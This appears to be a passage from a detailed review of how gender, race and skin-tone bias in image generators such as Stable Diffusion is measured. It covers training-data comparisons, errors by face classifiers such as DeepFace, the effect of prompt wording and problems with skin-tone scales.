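In another experiment, Seshadri and colleagues kept the original sample of training images and changed the prompts instead, using the images' captions word for word and generating ten images from each. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, but most of the captions state or imply a gender, which the generated images matched 98.41% of the time. The result for captions that didn't mention gender, 2.05 points, is more informative. It is still a best case, because these captions came from the model's own training data, and the researchers describe the experiment as a lower bound on amplification.

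### What remained unexplained

The remaining 4.35 points vary a lot by prompt. Amplification was significantly different from zero for the "portrait" and "at work" prompts, but not for "face" and "smiling". The result for "smiling" is weak evidence of no amplification, because the estimate was still 3.06 points.

Seshadri and colleagues suspect that subtler differences between captions and prompts explain some of the remainder. Stable Diffusion's text encoder, CLIP, may also contribute, but its training data isn't public, so the researchers couldn't isolate its effect. They also tested only one guidance strength, according to *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, and stronger guidance can add skew.

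A larger problem is which occupations the averages leave out. The formula ignores which gender is in the majority, so an occupation that went from 30% women in the training images to 70% in the generated ones would score 0. To avoid such results, Seshadri and colleagues excluded every occupation in which the majority switched. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the "face" prompt, their published figures imply that this removed 14 of the 62 occupations, including these four:

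| Occupation | Women in training images | Women in generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 30.2% | 82.5% |
| Writer | 30.2% | 73.3% |
| Graphic designer | 52.8% | 11.8% |
| Supervisor | 65.2% | 18.3% |

Women's share of the generated images differed from their share of the training images by an average of 30 percentage points in the 14 excluded occupations and 12 points in the other 48. We therefore learn least from the study about the occupations where the model departed furthest from its data. Eight of the 14 shifted towards women and six towards men, so a general lean towards one gender can't explain these differences.

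Some of these differences may come from the caption search. A search for "baker" can return people with that surname, for example, and "writer" can appear in a caption about someone else. The prompt also affects the results. Among surgeons, the "portrait" prompt produced 15.6% women and the "face" prompt 82.5%. Five occupations, including supervisors and dentists, switched majority with every prompt in both versions of the model, and Seshadri and colleagues have no explanation for this.

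### What this reference can and can't answer

Training images show where a workforce gap comes from. The gap is the sum of two differences:

images − workforce = (images − training data) + (training data − workforce)

The table applies this to three occupations, using the "face" prompt, all training captions that name the job, and the US workforce shares from earlier sections.

| Occupation | Women in workforce | Women in training images | Women in generated images | Training data − workforce | Images − training data |
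|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 29% | 15.0% | 2.6% | −14.0 | −12.4 |
| Programmer | 22.1% | 23.0% | 0.2% | +0.9 | −22.8 |
| Nurse | 86.8% | 88.8% | 100% | +2.0 | +11.2 |

About half of the gap for chief executives already existed in the training images. For programmers, women's share of the training images was slightly above their share of the workforce, so the whole gap arose between the data and the output. Matching the data to the workforce would therefore not close it. Changing the captions might help more, because the last column includes the effect of their wording. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people type.

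The training data can't show whether a skew is acceptable. A generator that exactly matched the gender mix in LAION's images of chief executives would have an amplification score of 0, but would still show women at about half their share of actual chief executives. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that bias may be undesirable even when a model only preserves it. The mix of people in LAION reflects which pictures websites publish and how they caption them, and there is no obvious reason to treat it as a standard for who should appear. Developers can also change this reference by filtering the data before training, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2.

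Correcting for captions doesn't make the skew smaller for users either. Someone who types "a photo of the face of a mechanic" will still see a higher proportion of men than in the training images of mechanics as a whole. The original 12.57-point figure fairly describes that difference and is misleading only as evidence that the model exaggerates what it learned.

### Later evidence

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, avoided the caption problem by training models that take no prompt. One dataset contained more than 200,000 celebrity photos labeled for attributes such as "male", "eyeglasses" and "young". They ran the same classifier on 10,000 generated images and on real photos held back from training. The share of images with a given attribute differed between the two sets by an average of 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut attributes,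 including "male", and 3.25 points for attributes on a spectrum, including "young". Many faces lie close to the classifier's dividing line between young and not young, so a slight change in appearance can move many of them across it.

This supports the view that a diffusion model adds little gender skew without a prompt or guidance. It doesn't test whether a model exaggerates the link between a job and a gender, because the photos had no occupations. A smaller diffusion model trained on the same photos produced larger shifts, so model size also matters.

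Zhang and colleagues consider the earlier evidence on Stable Diffusion inconclusive. They contrast Seshadri and colleagues' result with that of Friedrich and colleagues, who found amplification after selecting training images by their similarity to the prompt, regardless of their captions. That method can find images of engineers whose captions don't include the word "engineer", but it relies on the associations a network has learned. If the network associates engineers with men, it will select too many men, and the training data will look more skewed than it is.

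In the largest extension, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled almost 200 million people in an earlier LAION dataset. They then used Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 to generate up to 100 usable images for each of 3,710 words, mostly social roles and occupations. For the main set of roles, they compared women's share of these images with their share of the training images whose captions contained the word. A straight line fitted to the results explained 64% of the variation for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4.

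The abstract summarises this as predicting 60–70% of gender bias from the data. The figure is the share of variation that a straight line explains, so the remaining 30–40% isn't a measure of how much bias the model added. If a model doubled every distance from an even split, 40% women in the data would become 30% in the images, and 60% would become 70%. A straight line would then explain 100% of the variation, even though the model amplified every imbalance. Some of the unexplained variation may also be due to caption wording, because the researchers didn't separate captions that mention gender from those that don't. They also compared the images with LAION-400M, although the models had trained on subsets of LAION-5B. The study is strong evidence that the data largely determine which roles the model depicts as male or female, but it doesn't show how much the model amplifies the imbalances.

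The same researchers found their results for race inconclusive, because too few images of people who weren't White had captions containing the words. Their classifier also left more than half of the people it found without a race label. A training-data reference for race would therefore be much less reliable than one for gender.

How much a model amplifies skew can vary with its sampling settings. Roos and colleagues, whose small model could be more or less skewed than its training data, argue that the distribution a model has learned is the one it produces with a very large number of denoising steps. Users mostly see images made with far fewer steps.

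Skew can also increase after the original training. Luo and colleagues tested three faster versions of SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model. Developers had made these versions by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another in fewer steps. All three had worse bias scores than the original SDXL. Luo and colleagues call this "bias amplification", but their baseline is the original model's output, not its training data. Girrbach and colleagues, in their earlier study of activities and occupations, used the term for a comparison with the US workforce. Results under these different definitions can't confirm or contradict one another.

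Later papers also repeat the initial finding without the correction. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) cites Seshadri and colleagues for the claim that training amplifies biases beyond those in the data, and *Stay Fair!* cites them similarly. Neither mentions that differences between captions and prompts accounted for most of the measured amplification.

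### The need for open training data

Outsiders can't run this test on most leading generators. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found that training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. Midjourney scored 14 out of 100. According to Stanford University (2025), it shared no information about the data behind its models, and IBM was the only company of the 13 that gave outsiders such as auditors access to its training data. Being able to download a model doesn't necessarily help, because developers often release models without the data.

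Even LAION-5B has changed slightly. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,000 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in it, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). LAION later released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, after using two partner organisations' lists of links to suspected material to remove those links. Removing a few thousand links from billions would hardly change the share of female engineers. Dead links are a bigger obstacle to repeating the study, because LAION distributes web addresses and not images. Girrbach and colleagues could recover only 90.7% of LAION-400M in September 2022.

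A newer model could make the test possible again. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a generator entirely on public datasets and released the model, the code and the steps for preparing the data. The model performs competitively with leading models on five benchmarks, none of which measures demographic skew.

Auditing i1, however, would require a different approach to captions. Zeng and colleagues had another AI model write a paragraph-long description of each training image, because long captions produced a stronger generator. They found that these captions also made the generator worse at following short prompts, so they expanded prompts before generation. A neutral prompt such as "a photo of a nurse" resembles these captions even less than it resembled LAION's. If the captions nearly always mention gender, as the machine-written captions in Stable Bias did, there may be too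 few gender-neutral captions to compare with the prompt. The captioning model also has to infer many people's jobs from their clothes and surroundings, so its stereotypes could affect which training images count as pictures of nurses.

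## Four Stable Diffusion versions: how labelling and wording move the result

Auditors who can't see a model's training data can still compare its versions. Gupta and Brown compared four versions of Stable Diffusion on ten occupations historically dominated by men and ten historically dominated by women. Each version generated 20 images per occupation with each of five templates, for 8,000 images in total. The settings and random seeds were the same throughout, so the comparison is well controlled. The labels are less reliable, since DeepFace classified 40% of the nurses from SDXL as men, while two other audits of SDXL found almost no male nurses.

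| Version | Men in images | Mean workforce gap for women | Same gap, ten "female" jobs | Mean distance from 50% | Sensitivity to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 | −41.1 | 28.9 | 9.6 |
| SD 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 | −39.8 | 31.5 | 12.0 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | −31.2 | −45.9 | 32.5 | 12.0 |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 | −26.0 | 29.1 | 13.3 |

*Results from Gupta and Brown. All columns except the share of men are in percentage points.*

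The share of men barely changed from SD 1.5 to SD 2.1, rose in SDXL and fell in SD 3 Medium. The mean workforce gap follows the same pattern, but it isn't independent evidence. Women's shares of the 20 jobs average 50.35% in Gupta and Brown's figures, so the mean gap is women's overall share of the images minus about 50 percentage points. Gaps in opposite directions also cancel out in the mean.

SD 3 Medium, the newest version, was no closer to an even split than SD 1.5. It drew more women as teachers and social workers, but 98% of its pilots were men, compared with 80% to 88% in the earlier versions. It was clearly the closest version to the workforce reference, so the paper's title, *Newer Is Not Fairer*, fits an even-split reference better than a workforce one.

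*SCALEX* (2025), which uses no face classifier, supports part of this pattern. It compared a model's internal representation of each neutral prompt with those of that prompt's male and female variants, and found stronger gender bias in SDXL than in SD 1.5.

Gupta and Brown also tried OpenAI's GPT Image 1 on five occupations, with 20 images each. In their table, men make up 80% of programmers, 100% of construction workers, 70% of firefighters, 65% of cleaners and 35% of nurses, an average of 70%. The four Stable Diffusion versions averaged 84.5% for the same jobs. (The paper's text gives 68.5% for GPT Image 1, which is impossible with 100 images.) Gupta and Brown stress that the comparison is exploratory. They picked the five jobs because the Stable Diffusion results were especially stereotyped, which favours any other generator. GPT Image 1's pictures also had twice the width and height,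 so DeepFace may have labelled them more accurately.

### The same jobs in other audits

In the 4,000 images of the ten jobs historically dominated by women, DeepFace labelled 57.6% of the people as men. It labelled 52% to 70% of hair stylists as men, depending on the version, and 71% to 80% of social workers as men in the three older versions. Gupta and Brown conclude that the models reverse the usual stereotype in these jobs.

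Other audits of nurses found the opposite:

| Model | Audit | Who or what labelled the images | Women among nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of Stable Diffusion | Naik and Nushi | Crowd workers | Almost 100% |
| SD 1.5 | Gupta and Brown | DeepFace | 65% |
| SDXL | AlDahoul and colleagues | Their own classifier | 99.3% |
| SDXL | *Beyond the Prompt* | The researchers | 100% |
| SDXL | Gupta and Brown | DeepFace | 60% |

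The disagreement changes the direction of the gap between SDXL's images and the workforce. Women are 87% of US registered nurses in Gupta and Brown's reference, so SDXL drew 27 points too few women by their count and 12 or 13 points too many by the other two counts.

For social workers, the best comparison is Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023). Its reporters generated 300 Stable Diffusion images for each of 14 jobs and three crime-related categories, and labelled gender by hand because software often mistakes women of colour for men. More than half of the social workers were women with darker skin. Bloomberg doesn't give the model version, but its result is very far from Gupta and Brown's.

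A male majority in a "female" job may come from the prompt's wording, so it is not always suspicious. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) found that SD 1.5 generated mostly women as elementary school teachers, while 76% to 83% of the teachers in Gupta and Brown's three older versions were men. But Gupta and Brown's prompt was "teacher", which also covers secondary schools and universities. AlDahoul and colleagues used the same word with SDXL and found 35.2% women.

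### DeepFace's errors on women

DeepFace's gender model has an accuracy of 97.44%, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Its performance on generated faces varies widely between studies. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested it on 1,832 generated faces of known gender. DeepFace was right 92.7% of the time, while FairFace and CLIP were each right more than 99% of the time. In *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024), DeepFace's average F1 score against human labels was 0.81, on a scale that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and where 1 is perfect.

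Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, measured the errors on women separately. They prompted SD 2.1 and SD 3.5 Medium for front-facing photos of men and women with various traits, cropped the images to the face, and ran three gender classifiers on them. DeepFace correctly labelled 68.7% of the "happy" women in the SD 2.1 images but only 11.3% of the "unhappy" ones. An earlier study, *My Kind of Woman* (2024), reports an error rate of 85.86% for "unattractive" Black women.

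These rates may overstate DeepFace's errors because Doh and colleagues treated the gender in the prompt as the correct answer. If SD 2.1 was asked for a woman but drew someone who looked like a man, they counted DeepFace's label of "man" as wrong. However, *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) also found that three other gender classifiers were generally less accurate for women than for men, and least accurate for African-American women.

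Gupta and Brown checked their labels. One of them looked at 50 randomly chosen images and agreed with DeepFace on 48, or 96%. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 86% to 99%. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well DeepFace labels women when most of the people are men. If the true accuracy were 86% and DeepFace mistook only 2% of men for women, it would have recognised 64% of the women.

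The face detector is another possible source of error. Gupta and Brown report that a face was detected in every image, but they had turned off the setting that makes DeepFace stop when it finds no face. With that setting off, the program analyses the whole image as if it were a face, so a cleaner seen from behind would still get a gender label.

### Correcting for classifier error

An auditor who knows how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake can correct the result. Let T be the true share of women in the images. The hit rate h is the share of women whom the classifier labels as women, and the false-positive rate f is the share of men whom it labels as women. Correctly labelled women then make up T·h of all images, and mislabelled men make up (1 − T)·f, so

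observed share = T·h + (1 − T)·f = f + T·(h − f)

Solving for T gives the correction:

true share = (observed share − f) / (h − f)

In an invented example, half the images show women, and the classifier labels 70% of women (h = 0.70) and 2% of men (f = 0.02) as women. The audit's measured share of women is then 0.5 · 0.70 + 0.5 · 0.02 = 0.36. The corrected share is (0.36 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02) = 0.50, which matches the true share.

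The same classifier would cause little error for a job with few women. If the true share of women were 5%, the audit would report 5.4%, because the few missed women and the few mislabelled men nearly cancel out. If the true share were 90%, the audit would report 63%. A classifier that misses women therefore distorts the result for nursing far more than for programming, and can make a generator that exaggerates the female majority in nursing appear to understate it.

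This may be what happened with SDXL. Suppose that DeepFace recognised 60% of the women in SDXL's images and mistook 2% of the men for women. The table applies these rates to AlDahoul and colleagues' results, which come from 10,000 images per job and a classifier that made no gender errors in a test on SDXL faces.

| Job | Women, AlDahoul and colleagues | Expected from DeepFace | Women, Gupta and Brown |
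|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 99.3% | 59.6% | 60% |
| Teacher | 35.2% | 22.4% | 17% to 24% |
| Cleaner | 10.1% | 7.9% | 9% |
| Programmer | 0.6% | 2.3% | 3% |
| Firefighter | 0.0% | 2.0% | 2% |

*The range for teachers covers the three older versions.*

The match for nurses and firefighters is automatic, because the two assumed rates come from those rows. The other three rows also fit, but they are a weak test. The prompts also differed. AlDahoul and colleagues asked for a "closeup headshot facing forward", while some of Gupta and Brown's templates asked for a workplace scene. Gupta and Brown also generated images at 512 × 512 pixels, although SDXL's developers designed it for 1,024 × 1,024. Either difference could have changed who appeared in the images, and both could have made faces harder to label. A hit rate of 60% is also slightly below what the 50-image check allows for all four versions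 together, so DeepFace probably isn't the whole explanation.

The next table applies the correction to Gupta and Brown's totals, again with a false-positive rate of 2%.

| Assumed hit rate | Women, all 20 jobs (23.6% before correction) | Women, ten "female" jobs (42.4% before correction) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 43% |
| 85% | 26% | 49% |
| 70% | 32% | 59% |
| 60% | 37% | 70% |

Gupta and Brown argue that only an implausibly large error could explain away the overall male majority, and the middle column supports them. The shortage of women relative to the workforce also holds, since women average about 50% of workers across all 20 jobs and 81% in the ten "female" ones. The reversed stereotype, a male majority in the "female" jobs, is much less secure because it disappears once the hit rate falls below about 83%, which is well within the range that the check allows.

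Classifier error could also create or hide differences between versions. Suppose women made up 40% of the images from both SDXL and SD 3 Medium. If the classifier correctly identified 45% of the women in the SDXL images and 72% in the SD 3 Medium images, that would be enough to produce the reported fall in men's share from 81.0% to 70.1%. Nobody has shown that the rates differed this much, but checking the classifier separately on each version's images would have settled it.

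Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested the same correction on generated images that people had labelled. One set came from StyleGAN2, an older kind of generator that takes no prompt, and 64.2% of its faces were labelled as women. A classifier with about 97% accuracy estimated the share at 61.0%, and the correction raised this to 63.8%. Even an accurate classifier's error can therefore be larger than some of the improvements reported for methods of reducing bias.

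Teo and colleagues estimated the error rates from real photographs, which worked because their classifiers performed similarly on real and generated faces. Doing the same with DeepFace would be risky, given the results on SD 2.1. The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same for every job, which is doubtful if smiling women are easier to recognise and images of some jobs show more smiling.

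Correcting an estimate also makes it less precise. In the invented example, 100 images would give a margin of error of ±9.4 points around the observed 36%. Dividing by h − f widens the margin to ±13.8 points around the corrected 50%, before allowing for any uncertainty in the hit rate. If the auditor believed the hit rate was 80% instead of 70%, the corrected share would be 44%.

### How wording changes the pictures

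Small changes in wording can shift the share of women even when the prompt names no job. Teo and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion four prompts beginning "A photo with the face of" and had people label the results. Women appeared in 18.6% of the images for "an individual", 22.6% for "one person", 26.2% for "a human being" and 54.8% for "a person".

Words such as "headshot", "portrait" and "at work" could have similar effects because they appear in different kinds of captions. A "headshot" is often a picture of an actor or an office employee, while "at work" suggests a workshop or building site. The model learns who tends to appear in each kind of picture and combines this with what it has learned about the job. Wording can even change which gender is in the majority, as it did for images of surgeons in Seshadri and colleagues' study.

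Gupta and Brown scored sensitivity to wording as the standard deviation of men's share across their five templates. The score rose from 9.6 points in SD 1.5 to 13.3 in SD 3 Medium, and they conclude that newer models are less consistent. But each template had only 20 images per job. If a model were equally likely to draw a woman or a man whatever the wording, each template's share would have a standard error of √(0.5 · 0.5 / 20), or 11.2 points. Chance alone would then typically produce a sensitivity score of about 10. For a job whose images show men 95% of the time, chance would produce a score of 4 or 5.

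Chance can therefore explain at least part of the paper's finding that wording matters more for the "female" jobs, since those were closer to an even split. But the averages over all 20 jobs are higher than chance would easily produce, so wording probably does matter. The score also includes any effect of wording on the labels, because DeepFace may misread more faces in workplace scenes, where they are smaller than in headshots. The paper doesn't give the shares for each template, so readers can't tell which words favoured men.

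*Beyond the Prompt* provides cleaner evidence on wording because its four researchers labelled all the images themselves. They used six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to generate portraits of cardiologists, hospital directors, nurses, paramedics and surgeons. Each prompt either had no extra description or specified an "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral" portrait. They generated 100 images for each combination, or 15,000 in total.

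All 3,000 nurses were women, but the share of men among surgeons varied by model. Averaged over the five wordings, it was 92% to 100% in five models and only 23% in FLUX.1. Men make up 78% of US surgeons in Gupta and Brown's reference, so FLUX.1 produced far too few men and the other five models produced too many.

| Model and job | Men, no extra word | Men, "corporate" | Men, "beautiful" |
|---|---|---|---|
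| FLUX.1, surgeon | 17% | 67% | 5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, paramedic | 79% | 94% | 21% |
| SDXL, paramedic | 82% | 72% | 20% |
| HiDream-I1, hospital director | 72% | 25% | 15% |
| Qwen-Image, surgeon | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Selected results from Beyond the Prompt. The counts behind the 94% add up to 110 images, so the true figure may be 84%.*

"Beautiful" never increased the share of men for any job in any model, and often greatly reduced it. The effect of "corporate" was less consistent. *Beyond the Prompt* concludes that the word reinforces male depictions, which is true of FLUX.1, where men's share rose for every job except nurse. In SDXL it fell slightly for the same four jobs, and in HiDream-I1 it fell by 47 percentage points for hospital directors. Even "neutral" reduced the share of men among HiDream-I1's hospital directors from 72% to 46%.

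Gupta and Brown sensibly recommend testing at least three to five phrasings, but the average still depends on which phrasings an auditor chooses. For FLUX.1's surgeons, the plain and "corporate" prompts together average 42% men, while the plain and "beautiful" prompts average 11%. Reporting each phrasing separately shows this variation, but requires about 100 images for each.

The plain prompts in *Beyond the Prompt* also contained style wording. All 15,000 images came from prompts that began "high quality, detailed and ultra realistic photography, 4K, HDR", because 5 of 100 test images made without those words didn't look like photographs. The researchers didn't report whether this opening also changed the mix of women and men.

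## The University of Virginia audit: race, skin tone and the choice of population

Most of the audits so far focused on gender. Race is harder to audit because it has more categories, people disagree more about who belongs in each, and the reference shares vary widely between countries. Mucher and colleagues, at the University of Virginia, compared the racial mix in generated images with US census data and measured skin colour separately. They tested Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. All three are faster, cheaper versions of other models, which may behave differently.

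### Jobs, places and surnames

The researchers wrote 150 prompts, covering 50 occupations, 50 places ("A person from Baltimore") and 50 surnames ("A person with the last name Chen"). Each model generated 100 images per prompt, or 15,000 images per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the person in each image as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or other.

| Prompts | Imagen 4 Fast | Flux Schnell | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
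|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.313 | 0.330 | 0.420 |
| Places | 0.325 | 0.299 | 0.412 |
| Surnames | 0.299 | 0.302 | 0.523 |
| All prompts | 0.312 | 0.310 | 0.452 |

*Average total variation distance (TVD) from US census data, from Mucher and colleagues.*

Stable Diffusion was clearly the furthest from the census, but for occupations the order of the other two models is uncertain. Their scores varied so much from job to job that the averages have standard errors of about 0.02, and the gap between them is only 0.017. A different set of 50 jobs could easily reverse their order. The paper's confidence intervals are narrower, apparently because they account only for the variation from generating new images of the same jobs.

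The choice of prompts probably raised all the scores. For each racial group, Mucher and colleagues picked jobs, places and surnames in which that group is especially well represented. A generator that gave every job the same mix as the whole US workforce would do fairly well on ordinary jobs and badly on these.

All three models generated too few Black people. Imagen's shortfall was the largest, with 172 people labelled Black, about 1% of its images. It underrepresented Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%. Imagen and Flux generated too many White people, and Imagen's surplus for occupations was 20%. Stable Diffusion generated too few White and Hispanic people. It generated too many Asian people as chief executives and actors but too few as nail technicians, so its errors weren't just a general bias toward one group.

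The surname results suggest that the models have most trouble with names that are common in more than one group. For "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim", every model had a TVD below 0.1. For "Charles", a surname with a relatively large share of Black people, every model drew too few Black people. A model can get "Chen" nearly right by learning one strong association, but for "Charles" it has to get the proportions right.

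Gupta and Brown also found mostly White people in images from the four Stable Diffusion versions they tested, with averages of 56.3% in jobs historically dominated by men and 62.0% in those dominated by women. The share rose slightly from the oldest version to the newest. Their classifier, DeepFace, put 8.9% of the images in a separate Middle Eastern category, but US census data have usually counted Middle Eastern people as White. By that definition, the overall White share would be about 68% instead of 59%.

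### How far to trust the race labels

Two members of the Virginia team labelled 300 randomly chosen images themselves. To compare their labels with each other and with Gemini's, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two people label 100 faces, and each labels 80 White and 20 Black. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 68% of the faces (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

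Gemini agreed with the two researchers a little less (average kappa 0.715) than they agreed with each other (0.786). Both values count as "substantial" agreement on a common rule of thumb. No classifier could have matched both researchers perfectly, because they sometimes disagreed.

Raters agreed much less on the Hispanic category, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.463. When they disagreed about a Hispanic label, the other label was White in 59% of cases and Asian in 33%. These disagreements are unsurprising because Hispanic people may be of any race.

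Gemini used the Hispanic label more often than either human did, partly for people the humans considered White. The surplus of White people in Imagen's and Flux's images and the shortage of Hispanic people in Stable Diffusion's are therefore probably larger than reported. The audit's findings of a shortage of White people in Stable Diffusion's images and a surplus of Hispanic people in Imagen's images for places are less certain.

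These errors can't easily explain Stable Diffusion's distance from the census. Moving 5 of every 100 images from Hispanic to White changes the TVD by at most 0.05, so Gemini would have to make far more mistakes on Stable Diffusion's images than on the others to produce a gap of about 0.1.

### Four measures of skin tone

Skin tone is also hard to measure, though it seems to avoid these arguments about categories. The six-step Fitzpatrick scale comes from research on sunburn and runs from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. Auditors can't observe how a generated face reacts to sun, so they have to assign a type by colour, which the scale wasn't designed for. The scale also distinguishes light tones more finely than dark ones. As Thong, Joniak and Xiang explain in *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023), it originally had four types for white skin and later gained types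 for brown and dark skin.

The ten-step Monk scale uses visible colour and covers dark skin better. But strong light can make someone at step 10 look like step 3, according to *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026). *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) points out that the scale's reference colours also lack a fixed lighting standard. Mucher and colleagues found it hard to tell neighbouring steps apart by sampling colours.

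They used CIELAB instead, a colour system that approximates human vision with three numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. Researchers combine these numbers in two common ways:

individual typology angle (ITA) = arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

hue angle = arctan(b* / a*)

A higher ITA means lighter skin, and a higher hue angle means yellower, less red skin. Thong and colleagues separate light from dark skin at an L* of 60 and red from yellow skin at a hue angle of 55°. They describe 28° as the usual dividing line for ITA. The next table applies these cut-offs to an invented face.

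| Change to the picture | L* | a* | b* | ITA | Hue angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 (light) | 12 | 18 | 34° (light) | 56° (yellow) |
| Dimmer light | 56 (dark) | 12 | 18 | 18° (dark) | 56° (yellow) |
| Yellow colour filter | 62 (light) | 12 | 24 | 27° (dark) | 63° (yellow) |
| Blush on the cheeks | 62 (light) | 18 | 18 | 34° (light) | 45° (red) |

Dimming the light makes this face "dark" on both lightness measures. The 6-point drop in L* is realistic, because Thong and colleagues found that relighting a face with software changed L* by up to 6 points. The relighting hardly changed the hue angle. A yellow filter changes the ITA without changing L*. Blush turns the hue from yellow to red but has no effect on the ITA, which doesn't use a*.

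*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* describes warm colour grading, cinematic lighting and visible blush on many of the women, effects that image generators often add. Its pipeline used the background to correct the colour balance and excluded the eyes and lips, but the skin it measured included areas with blush.

Mucher and colleagues reduced the problem by requesting an ID-style photo with a clean background. They then averaged all the pixels that their software recognised as skin, including any in shadow. Thong and colleagues' method groups the skin pixels into five clusters by colour and drops the two darkest, which removes many shadows and beards. The two methods could therefore give different values for the same picture.

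The actual skin colour of a real person in a photograph could be checked with better lighting or a measuring instrument, but a generated face has no actual skin to check. An auditor can reasonably either correct for the lighting to estimate the skin colour a viewer would infer, or skip the correction and measure the colours on the screen.

### People and AI models on the Monk scale

Human raters are an alternative and automatically allow for lighting, but they often disagree about the exact skin tone. Matias and colleagues found that annotators following a ten-page protocol gave people the same Monk step only 38.8% of the time, though they were within one step of each other 88% of the time. Audits are therefore more reliable when they report broad bands than when they report small differences between neighbouring steps.

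Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, compared people with AI models that can interpret pictures. They presented the work at a student workshop of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They used a public set of 1,515 photographs of 19 people in varied lighting, each with a reference Monk step. Sixty volunteers, recruited through QR codes in university buildings in Munich, each labelled 108 images.

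| Rater | Average error, in Monk steps | Correct band (1–3, 4–6 or 7–10) | Kappa for the bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 81% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.98 | 79% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 71% | 0.57 |
| Best human | 1.20 | 72% | 0.60 |
| Average human | 1.46 | 59% | 0.34 |

*Results from Maurya and colleagues.*

GPT-5 mini did better than every volunteer on all three measures, though it gave the exact step for only about 35% of the images. The comparison is a little unfair to the volunteers, who were library visitors rather than trained annotators. The test also used real photographs, and Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to generated images.

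General-purpose models may still be better than some specialised tools. Matias and colleagues tested an earlier program that assigns Monk steps by colour, and on their photographs it was within one step of the right answer 28% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

### Skin tone and pay

Bloomberg's 2023 study, an early attempt to connect skin tone in generated images with pay, compared Stable Diffusion's images of seven high-paying jobs, such as judge and engineer, with those of seven low-paying jobs, such as dishwasher and cashier. According to *Stable Biases*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, the reporters averaged the skin colour in each image and sorted the results into six types on a dermatologists' scale. This must be the Fitzpatrick scale, although Mucher and colleagues call it the Monk scale in one passage.

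People with lighter skin dominated the images of high-paying jobs, and people with darker skin appeared more often in those of low-paying jobs. The results for crime-related prompts were more extreme, with over 80% of "inmates" in the three darkest skin types. The reporters warned that skin colour isn't race, so these shares can't be compared directly with the racial make-up of a job.

Maurya and colleagues varied family income while keeping the job fixed, which a comparison of judges with dishwashers can't do. For each of 210 occupations, they asked three commercial generators for, say, an accountant "from a high income family" or "from a low income family", then had GPT-5 mini label the 2,515 usable portraits. Light skin, which they defined as Monk steps 1 to 5, appeared in 96% of the high-income portraits and 69% of the low-income ones. On average, the low-income portraits were about 1.5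 steps darker for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, 1.6 for GPT-5 Image Mini and 0.8 for Grok 2 Image.

These prompts mention income, so they aren't neutral, but the comparison needs no reference population. The main weakness is the labelling. GPT-5 mini was given the whole portrait, so it might rate a poorly dressed person as darker. The low-income portraits may also have had dimmer lighting. Asking for a plain background, a neutral expression and no makeup reduced the income gap slightly, but that could be due to chance. Measuring L* on the same portraits would have helped to rule out an effect of clothing on the ratings, but not an effect of lighting.

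Mucher and colleagues looked only at people labelled Black in Flux Schnell's occupation images and found no significant link between pay and skin tone. This doesn't contradict Bloomberg's result. If a generator gave all Black people the same skin tone and drew them only in low-paid jobs, Bloomberg's method would show a strong link and the Virginia method would show none.

### Why race and skin tone can't stand in for each other

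Of the three models in the Virginia audit, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo produced images whose racial mix was furthest from the census, but whose skin tones were the most varied and, on average, the darkest. Imagen 4 Fast was much closer to the census and produced the lightest and most uniform skin tones. The rankings can differ because a census comparison measures how closely the images match one particular racial mix, while a measure of variety depends on the range of skin tones, whatever the mix.

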